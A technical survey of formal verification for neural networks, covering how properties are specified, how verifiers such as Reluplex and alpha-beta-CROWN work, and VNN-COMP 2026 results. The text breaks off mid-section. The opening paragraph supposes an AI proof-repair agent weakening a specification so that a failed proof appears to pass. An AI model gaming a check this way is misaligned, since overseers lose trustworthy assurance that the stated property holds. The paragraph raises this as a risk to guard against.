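AI agents are well suited to repairing proofs that break when software changes. The theorem already exists, the old proof shows roughly how the argument goes, and the proof assistant's kernel checks whether the new proof works. Agents could take over much of the re-proving that made some small changes to seL4 so laborious. But a proof may fail after an update because the update introduced a bug, and an agent that can edit the specification could make the error message disappear by weakening the theorem. A person should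 therefore have to approve any change to the specification, even if the agent can rewrite the proof freely.

These theorems are about ordinary code, not about the AI that wrote the proofs. The theorem about libsignal would be just as true if a dishonest model had found the proof or someone had found it by luck. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Gemini, the model behind DeepMind's agents. Its behaviour comes from training, and it isn't clear what such a theorem should state.

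## Stating what a neural network must do

The network behind a car's camera should label every image of a pedestrian "pedestrian", but this requirement is hard to state mathematically. To prove it, a verifier would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that show pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by parked cars and people in carnival costumes. Anyone who had such a formula could use it in place of the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the task itself.

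Researchers have therefore concentrated on narrower properties that do have a formula.

### Properties that have a formula

Most of these properties combine a precondition P on the input with a postcondition Q on the output of the network f:

for every x, if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

If the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write such rules directly. The annual competition for neural network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, includes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of their rules have the form

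if a ≤ x ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d,

so that sensor readings in a given range must lead to an estimate in a given range.

*Local robustness* starts from one reference input x, such as a photograph, and requires the same answer for everything close to it:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the top class of f(x′) is the top class of f(x).

For images, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε limits how much each pixel may change.

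*Monotonicity* means that raising an input never lowers the output:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Some databases use a neural network to estimate how many records a search will return. If a user widens the search from ages 30–40 to ages 30–50, the estimate should not fall.

*Fairness* has many competing definitions. One that suits a verifier requires the same decision for two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex:

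if x and x′ agree on everything except sex, then f(x) = f(x′).

A network can satisfy this kind of fairness and still discriminate through related information, such as a career break. Monotonicity and this kind of fairness, like non-interference, compare two runs, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network.

Other properties cover the whole input space. One group of tests in the competition concerns *safety certificates*, networks that give each state s of a controlled machine a score B(s). In one common form, the requirement is

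for every state s, if B(s) ≥ 0, then s is safe and B(next state) ≥ 0.

This makes "B(s) ≥ 0" an invariant, except that training has produced it instead of a person.

No useful classifier can be locally robust around every possible input. A network that labels some images "cat" and others "dog" has a boundary between them, and two almost identical images on either side of it get different labels. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a weaker version of local robustness that allows the label to change near the boundary, where the network is not confident.

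### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known input-output rules are for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

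Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

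Property 1 is:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1,145 feet per second and intruder speed ≤ 60 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

Property 1 requires that the network not give "clear of conflict" too poor a score when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flying at no more than 66 km/h, and the aircraft itself is flying at over 1,250 km/h. It does not require the network to choose that advisory, so a network that gave "clear of conflict" 1,400 and "strong left" 900 would satisfy the property while ordering an unnecessary sharp turn.

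Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in the same situation. The first check found counterexamples in 35 networks, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The specification was too strong, and this became clear only after the proof failed.

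Property 3 is closer to what a passenger would care about. It requires that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But the formula applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and both flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds, and at 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. The property does not apply at 2,000 feet, where a warning would be more useful.

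There are ten such properties, and six of them apply to a single network each. They rule out some plainly bad advice, but they don't establish that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter. Stating even these properties was possible only because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds that an expert can reason about. Engineers could also compare the networks with the old table, and hardly any image classifier has a reference like that.

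### Local robustness as a stand-in for safety

For images, local robustness is the usual substitute. One set of competition tests uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 1/255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each may change by at most one step out of 255 in either direction. That allows up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465. A proof that covers them all rules out any adversarial example among them, but they all look like the same photograph to a person.

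Many harmless changes fall far outside this set. Suppose a black post is in front of a white wall and the camera moves so that the picture shifts by one pixel. Along the edge of the post, some pixels change from 0 to 255, which is 255 times the permitted change. Rain or a new camera angle can change the pixels just as much. An unfamiliar object is a different problem because there is no reference photograph to start from, and the network's options may not include a correct label.

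Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. A network that answers "stop sign" to every image is robust everywhere. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of local robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

Geng and colleagues measured how much these proofs can cover on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The provable neighbourhoods of the training images contained 0% of the test images. For one training image of a 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network classify it as an 8, so no proof around that image can cover changes that large. One test image had this as its closest training image but differed from it by much more, because two people's strokes rarely fall on the same pixels.

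As an alternative, Geng and colleagues record which ReLUs are nearly always on, or nearly always off, when the network processes training images of a 1. They then try to prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as a 1. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. The weakness is that the network itself defines the region, so the proof shows only that the network outputs 1 for inputs with the pattern, not that those inputs show a 1. One test image that followed the verified pattern for 1 is officially labeled 7. Geng and colleagues present it as an example of imperfect data, which may be right, but the proof can't show whether the label is wrong.

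Local robustness remains popular partly because it needs no expert, since any collection of labelled images supplies thousands of properties. According to *Verification of neural networks*, a page from the French research institute CEA-List, the standard tests are biased towards a narrow class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

### Camera movements and generated images

Some researchers start from a meaningful change, such as a camera movement, instead of setting pixel limits directly. The MetaRoom tests in the 2026 competition use a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. The designers calculate how bright or dark each pixel can become as the camera moves slightly along one line or turns about one axis, and the network must recognise the object for every combination of pixel values within those limits. This is an over-approximation, since most of these combinations match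 no camera position.

This is the right kind of property, but the movements are tiny, about 0.00001 metres in either direction or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in 10 microseconds. Covering one metre in one direction would take 50,000 such proofs, end to end.

Another approach uses a second network g to generate the changes. In one set of tests, g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z that controls how far the digit slants. The property is

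for all z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε, the top class of f(g(x, z)) is the correct label of x.

The set now contains slanted digits that look natural, and many are far from x when compared pixel by pixel. But g becomes part of the trusted base. If g never learned to produce some kind of slant that occurs in real handwriting, the theorem doesn't cover that slant.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) goes a step further and puts a network into the precondition. Instead of defining a stop sign in logic, one trains a network g to recognise stop signs and then proves, for example, that

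if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The paper suggests that regulators could publish such reference networks. This would at least give manufacturers a common standard, but the property would still hold if f and g both missed the same vandalised sign and the car drove past it.

### The gap between meaning and numbers

The problem is worse for text, because a network can't process a sentence directly. Another program first turns the sentence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers. In the competition's safeNLP tests, an embedding has 30 numbers, so each sentence is a point in a 30-dimensional space. One of the two networks tested detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other recognises medical questions.

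For each question, the designers generate rephrasings and draw the smallest box that contains all their embeddings:

lowᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ highᵢ, for i = 1 to 30.

The network must give the right answer at every point in the box. Almost none of those points is the embedding of a sentence, and nobody can tell what a point would mean by looking at it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. They measured it for the robot question by generating 144,500 variations of the original questions and counting how many landed inside each kind of region. They also used the verifier ERAN to try to prove the network correct on each region.

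| Region around each question | Variations inside | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of width 0.01 | 1.95% | 88.67% |
| Cube of width 0.1 | 38.47% | 0% |
| Box around variations with altered words | 47.67% | 1.80% |

The smallest cubes have the best result in the last column, but they contain hardly any new questions. Making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by 10^30, which helps explain why the proofs then fail. The boxes do better than cubes of similar volume because they are shaped to fit the sentences. Marabou, a more precise verifier, still proved only 11.69% of the boxes.

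A successful proof can guarantee a mistake. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If that sentence falls inside a verified box, the network is certain to misclassify it.

The same gap appears in much simpler data. Cordeiro and colleagues note that when a form encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, people usually let the verifier consider every value from 0 to 1, because checking the cases separately is slow. The verifier may then return 0.97 as a counterexample, even though the form only allows 0 or 1.

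### A language for specifications

Most verifiers accept these properties in a file format called VNN-LIB. Its first version could describe only one network with one input and one output, and it had no official grammar, so different tools accepted different files. It also had no compact notation for images. Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues show an example that takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

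Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out its successor in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, with an exact grammar and a mathematical meaning for every query, which they formalised in the proof assistant Agda. A query can now involve several networks, or several copies of one. For a network with a single input and output, the core of a monotonicity query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
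  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [1])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The last two lines describe a violation, in which U is at least as large as X but the network's output for U is smaller. If the verifier shows that no such pair exists, the network is monotone. The type "float32" means the query is about the 32-bit arithmetic a computer actually performs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic instead, and an author who accepts the risk of that assumption must now write "real". In 2026, every test in the competition's main track had a version in the new format.

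VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses several of the complaints that Cordeiro and colleagues made a year earlier, but not their main one. They want a language in which an engineer states a property once, in meaningful terms, and a compiler produces both the verifier's query and the training goal. People now often write the two separately, and researchers have found mismatches between them even for local robustness.

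One prototype is Vehicle. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, use it for a car that a network must keep on a road six metres wide in a gusty cross-wind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, x and y, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The specification is in metres:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

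The network works with rescaled readings, x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. In the verifier's query, the limits of ±3.25 therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and one of the two possible violations, c + 2x − y ≤ −1.25, becomes

16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75.

A road engineer could check the first version but would struggle with the second. In the talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) says of such queries that "nobody wants to write these by hand". Vehicle does the conversion automatically. A better language would prevent many such mistakes, but it would not define what counts as a pedestrian.

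### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way around that definition: specify the whole system and leave the learned component without an exact specification of its own. A self-driving car, for example, should keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves:

at every time t, if speed(t) > 0, then distance(t) ≥ d.

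This formula doesn't mention pedestrians, images or networks, and it is closer to what people want from the car than any statement about pixels.

It also shows which of the network's errors matter. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) applies the idea to an automatic braking system that detects obstacles with a camera. The method analyses the system twice, once as if the network were always right and once as if it were always wrong. If the car stops in time either way, the network's answer makes no difference, so the search for misleading images can concentrate on situations where the answer matters.

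The cross-wind example shows how a requirement on the system can lead to one on the network. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line, the wind's push changes by at most 1 metre per step from one step to the next, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. If the car was at p and is now at q, then without steering or a change in the wind it would drift by the same amount again, to 2q − p. Therefore

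next position = 2q − p + c + change in wind.

The network has only the readings x and y in place of q and p, so 2x − y can differ from 2q − p by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the network keeps c + 2x − y within 1.25, the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the rule applies again. Once the car has been on the road for two steps in a row, it stays there as long as the assumptions hold.

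This approach requires someone to describe the world around the system. One number describes the cross-wind, but Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. Cameras also bring back the original difficulty. If a network estimated the car's position from pictures, the assumption that each reading is within 0.25 metres of the truth would be a claim about the network's output for every possible picture of the road, and nobody has a formula for those pictures.

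## Proving a property of a neural network

A network small enough to check by hand is enough to show how verifiers work. This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for every permitted input. It is true, because the largest value y can reach is 2.

### Intervals and linear bounds

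The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The sum of two numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2, and so does their difference. Each ReLU therefore returns a value between 0 and 2, and the two values add up to at most 4. This gives the bound y ≤ 4, which is too weak to prove the property.

The calculation is sound, but it treats z₁ and z₂ as independent, when z₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and z₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1. In a deep network this loss of precision builds up, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

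Linear bounds preserve the connection by expressing every limit in terms of the inputs. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the straight line from its left end (l, 0) to its right end (u, u) never passes below it. The slope of that line is u/(u − l), which gives

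ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the bound is 0.5z + 1. Adding the bounds for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic did not account for. But 3 is still more than 2.5. The line is exact at z = −2 and z = 2 but 1 too high at z = 0.

In deeper networks, verifiers usually apply these bounds backwards from the output. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure, a form of *bound propagation*. The verifier replaces each ReLU in the last layer with a linear bound, substitutes the weighted sums that feed it, and repeats these steps layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a single linear formula. Its maximum over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input goes to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

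### Branch and bound

A ReLU complicates verification only if its input can be either positive or negative, in which case it is called *unstable*. *Branch and bound* splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, and calculates a new bound for each. If a bound is still too weak, the verifier splits that case again.

In the example, the verifier might start with z₁.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0, so y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2.
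- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns z₁. The linear bound is now 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier also splits on z₂.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ ≤ 2.

Every case gives y ≤ 2, so the property holds. Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off, but the case z₁ ≤ 0 covered two of them. The method is practical because one case can cover many combinations. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a case that the verifier settles after ten splits can cover up to 2^290 combinations.

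The same procedure refutes the claim that y ≤ 1.5. When both ReLUs are on, y is exactly 2x₁, so the network does reach the maximum of 2, for example at the input (1, 0), where z₁ and z₂ are both 1. In general, splitting every unstable ReLU leaves only linear problems, which standard methods solve exactly, so branch and bound is complete.

A verifier can also split the inputs, for example by treating x₁ below and above zero separately. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs but badly for images, since halving the range of each of 3,072 colour values would create 2^3072 boxes.

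### Reluplex

Splitting every ReLU in advance is feasible only for tiny networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead splits as late as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with values that break some of the limits and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU as two variables, its input z and its output a, and temporarily allows values that violate a = max(0, z).

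Suppose Reluplex is looking for an input that makes y at least 1.6. In outline, the search could start with every variable at 0. Since y is too small, it raises a₁ to 1.6. This means a₁ no longer matches z₁, so it raises z₁ to 1.6 by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6. That makes z₂ equal to 0.4, so a₂ must also become 0.4. All the constraints now hold, with y = 2, so the search has found a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 without splitting on any ReLU. In the published experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

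Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy problems about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. With a limit of four hours per problem, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

The ten real ACAS Xu properties were much harder. Reluplex proved Property 1, the limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant intruder, for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. This took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300. After each split, Reluplex recalculated the limits on the other ReLUs, and once it had split about 10% of them, the new limits often settled the rest. For another property, it found an input on which a network's output differed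 from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, a fault that simulations had already shown.

Proof time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. Proving local robustness around one reference point took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01, and 4 hours when each could vary by 0.1.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact approach is to describe the whole network to a general optimiser as a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch d, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If z is the input, with limits l and u, and a is the output, the constraints are

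a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, and a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

When d = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, so a must equal z. When d = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a must be 0 and z can't be positive.

To find the largest y, the optimiser first lets each switch d take any value between 0 and 1. The largest a this allows is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same line as before, so the first answer for the example is again 3. At (1, 0), both switches are 0.75 and each ReLU's output is calculated as 1.5 instead of its true value, 1. The optimiser then solves the cases d = 0 and d = 1 separately, which is branch and bound again.

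The limits l and u strongly affect the answer. With −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2, the constraints would still be correct, but the first answer would be 101 instead of 3. Verifiers therefore calculate tight limits before they start. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that suitable limits may not exist unless every input is bounded.

This encoding works best for small networks. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on image classifiers in which the running time of mixed-integer programming grew exponentially with the number of switches.

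### Zonotopes and star sets

Bound propagation is a kind of abstract interpretation, the method that Astrée uses on flight software. But the octagons and polyhedra that work for ordinary programs don't suit networks well. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to networks having a great many non-linear steps and usually no loops. Researchers have therefore developed other shapes for networks.

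A *zonotope* describes each value as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ and x₂ can serve as the unknowns. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) then form a diamond with half the area of the square that interval arithmetic uses. The corner (2, 2), which produced the bound of 4, lies outside the diamond.

A ReLU would bend the diamond into a shape that is no longer a zonotope, so the verifier adds a new unknown e to cover the error. For inputs between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, so

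ReLU(z) = 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1.

Adding the two ReLUs gives y = x₁ + 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, but the lower limit is poor, since y can never be negative. The method is fast because the verifier only has to add up the sizes of the coefficients to find the range.

A *star set* also uses shared unknowns but allows linear constraints on them, so it can represent each side of a split exactly by adding z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 as a constraint. In the example, this produces four pieces, on which y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0, and the largest value of y on any piece is 2. However, the number of pieces can double with every ReLU, and finding the limits of each piece requires solving a linear program.

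Exact star sets can also describe every counterexample instead of just one. For the claim y ≤ 1.5, the counterexamples are the inputs where x₁ is above 0.75 and x₂ lies between −x₁ and x₁, plus those in two small triangles next to that region. This shows an engineer how much of the input space is affected. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two tools built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT, and two built on star sets, nnenum and NNV.

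### α,β-CROWN

The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the tool adjusts to improve its bounds.

An α is the slope of the lower bound on an unstable ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the graph of ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose. The choice matters when a ReLU has a negative weight. Suppose the output of the example were ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). An upper bound on this output needs a lower bound on ReLU(z₂), which gives

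output ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂) = (0.5 − α)x₁ + (0.5 + α)x₂ + 1.

Setting α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3, while α = 0 gives 2, the true maximum. A large network can have thousands of these slopes, and the best value of one depends on the others. The verifier therefore adjusts them all together, a little at a time, in the direction that improves the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

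A β brings in what the verifier knows from its splits. Plain bound propagation can't use a condition such as z₁ ≤ 0 when it calculates limits for other ReLUs. Suppose the example had a third ReLU with the input z₃ = x₁, and the verifier is working on the case where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the third input can't be positive either. But plain bound propagation still gives it a range from −1 to 1. With two multipliers β₁ and β₂ that are not negative, the verifier can write

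x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂,

because subtracting a number that is zero or less never makes the right-hand side smaller. If both multipliers are 0, the limit is 1, as before. If both are 0.5, the right-hand side is exactly 0. The third ReLU is therefore off throughout this case, and the verifier doesn't need to split it.

Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, although a poor choice gives a looser one, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time. If the splits in a case contradict each other, increasing the multipliers improves the bound without limit, which shows that no input belongs to that case.

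Wang and colleagues proved that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program, if the limits on the hidden ReLUs are fixed. The main gain is speed. On 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, an older verifier that solved linear programs examined about 1,000 branches per property and took 2,368 seconds on average. With the same rule for choosing splits, their method examined about 510,000 branches and took 226 seconds. It ran out of time on 6% of the properties, compared with 36% for the older verifier.

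According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses *cutting planes*. These are extra linear constraints that hold for every real run of the network but exclude some of the impossible values that the approximation allows. In the example, the constraint a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 would exclude the point where both ReLUs appear to return 1.5. Some cutting planes come from the search itself, much as SAT solvers learn clauses. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that turns ReLUs 1 and 2 on and ReLU 3 off. In the rest of the search, it can add

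d₁ + d₂ + (1 − d₃) ≤ 2,

which excludes that combination.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. Finding a counterexample to a property of a ReLU network is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network on it and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange filled a gap in the original argument by showing that if a counterexample exists, then one exists that is short enough to write down. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

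To show that network verification is NP-complete, Katz and colleagues turned logical formulas into networks. The four clauses from the midpoint example can illustrate how:

(a or b), (a or c), (b or c), (not a or b).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 0 if both variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, so the last clause becomes 1 − ReLU(a − b). The network adds up the four results, and the total is 4 exactly when every clause is true, for instance when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1.

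But the inputs of a network can be fractions, and setting all three variables to 0.5 also gives a total of 4. The network therefore needs a second set of outputs, one for each variable:

ReLU(0.5 − a) + ReLU(a − 0.5).

This is the distance between a and 0.5. For inputs between 0 and 1, it equals 0.5 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The Reluplex paper's version of this test mistakenly accepted fractions, and the one above follows Sälzer and Lange's correction.

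The verifier's task is to prove that the total never reaches 4 while all three distances are 0.5. Any counterexample is a solution of the formula, and a proof shows that the formula has no solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore also be a fast SAT solver. Formulas with two variables per clause are easy to solve, but the construction also works with three, and that version of the problem is NP-complete.

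Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They also showed that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with everything else. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs that can be on or off.

Unless P equals NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every network. Faster computers help little in the worst case, where each additional ReLU can double the work. Someone could also obstruct an audit by building a formula that is hard to solve into a network.

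The networks in the NP-completeness proof are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary trained networks are hard to verify. SAT is also NP-complete, yet chip designers routinely rely on SAT solvers. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic, which takes little longer than running the network.

### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to make more progress on each branch. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses the fact that a bound too weak to prove a property over the whole input region may still prove it over part of that region. In the example, the linear bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 was too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5 everywhere, but it does prove the property wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, which is three quarters of the input square. The verifier can clip that part off and keep only the inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.

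On the smaller region, z₁ and z₂ both range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The line above the ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and the bound becomes

y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without splitting a single ReLU.

The method has two versions. One shrinks the box of inputs, as above, and takes less computation. The other is more thorough and also uses the constraints to tighten the limits on individual ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues added both to α,β-CROWN. The table shows the effect of the thorough version on three sets of competition tests, with the total time for the properties each version proved.

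| Networks | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with clipping | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for machines | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Parts of computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

The 96% drop in the first row saved only about a quarter of the time, because each subproblem now takes longer. In the last row, the extra work took more time than it saved. The ACAS Xu results also show how much faster verification has become since 2017. The verifier proved 139 properties in under three minutes, while Reluplex needed days for Property 1 alone, although on older hardware.

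Clipping helped most on a harder problem, proving that a network keeps a simulated quadcopter stable. α,β-CROWN had not finished the proof after three days without clipping, but it finished in 22 hours with the thorough version of clipping, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

The order of the splits also matters, especially at the start, because the verifier may have to repeat the work below a useless split in both halves. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out several candidates before choosing one. For each candidate, their method splits on it, splits again inside both halves, and measures the progress. One of their scores counts how many other ReLUs each half settles. If the numbers are a and b, the score is

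ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles five ReLUs in each half scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN already looks one split ahead. The method looks two splits ahead, but only for the early splits, because this takes longer.

The trial splits can also produce useful facts. For example, if a ReLU's input is at least 0.1 in one half and at least 0.3 in the other, the input is always positive, and the verifier never has to split the ReLU. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in α,β-CROWN and in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and solved up to 57% more problems.

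Other researchers improve the approximation itself. Bounds that treat each ReLU separately can only get so tight, whatever slopes are chosen. In the example, they can't get below 3 without splitting or clipping. A *multi-neuron* bound covers several ReLUs together, so it can include the constraint that ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) never exceeds 2. But a layer of 1,000 ReLUs has 499,500 pairs, so calculating such bounds for all of them takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, calculate them for only a few ReLUs, chosen by the rules verifiers normally use to decide where to split. On robustness tests with handwritten digits, Marabou solved 49% more problems with this addition and took 17% less time.

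Li and colleagues work on the opposite task, finding counterexamples. Verifiers usually try this first with the methods that attackers use, which can easily miss the worst input. Li and colleagues instead describe each ReLU exactly, with two numbers p and q that are not negative:

z = p − q, ReLU(z) = p, and pq = 0.

The last condition forces one of the two numbers to be zero. Anything the optimiser finds is therefore a real run of the network, up to a tiny numerical tolerance. It may not be the worst case, so the verifier still needs bound propagation to prove that no counterexample exists. On tests with digits and small photographs, this search found worse cases than a standard attack.

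Bound propagation has also begun to be used outside neural networks. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to general optimisation problems with products, logarithms and trigonometric functions. With three minutes per problem, its solver handled 421 of 505 standard test problems, compared with 401 for Gurobi.

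## How large a network can be verified and how far to trust the answer

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and 13 tools entered. Ladner and colleagues, who organised it, let each team choose one of three Amazon servers that cost the same to rent, and ten teams chose one with a graphics processor. A tool gained 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool in each set got 100, which made a set of 12 problems count as much as a set of 1,080.

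α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679.

Vibecheck was a new verifier written mostly by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University directed for two months. It combined known methods such as bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Vibecheck gave no incorrect results in the regular track. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, settled 1,378 problems and gave 58 incorrect results, although it entered only about half of the sets.

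### Size and difficulty

Many of the problems are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting, settled 46% of them. Nearly a third of the problems concern two networks that classify sentences, each with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). The table shows how the winner did on some typical sets.

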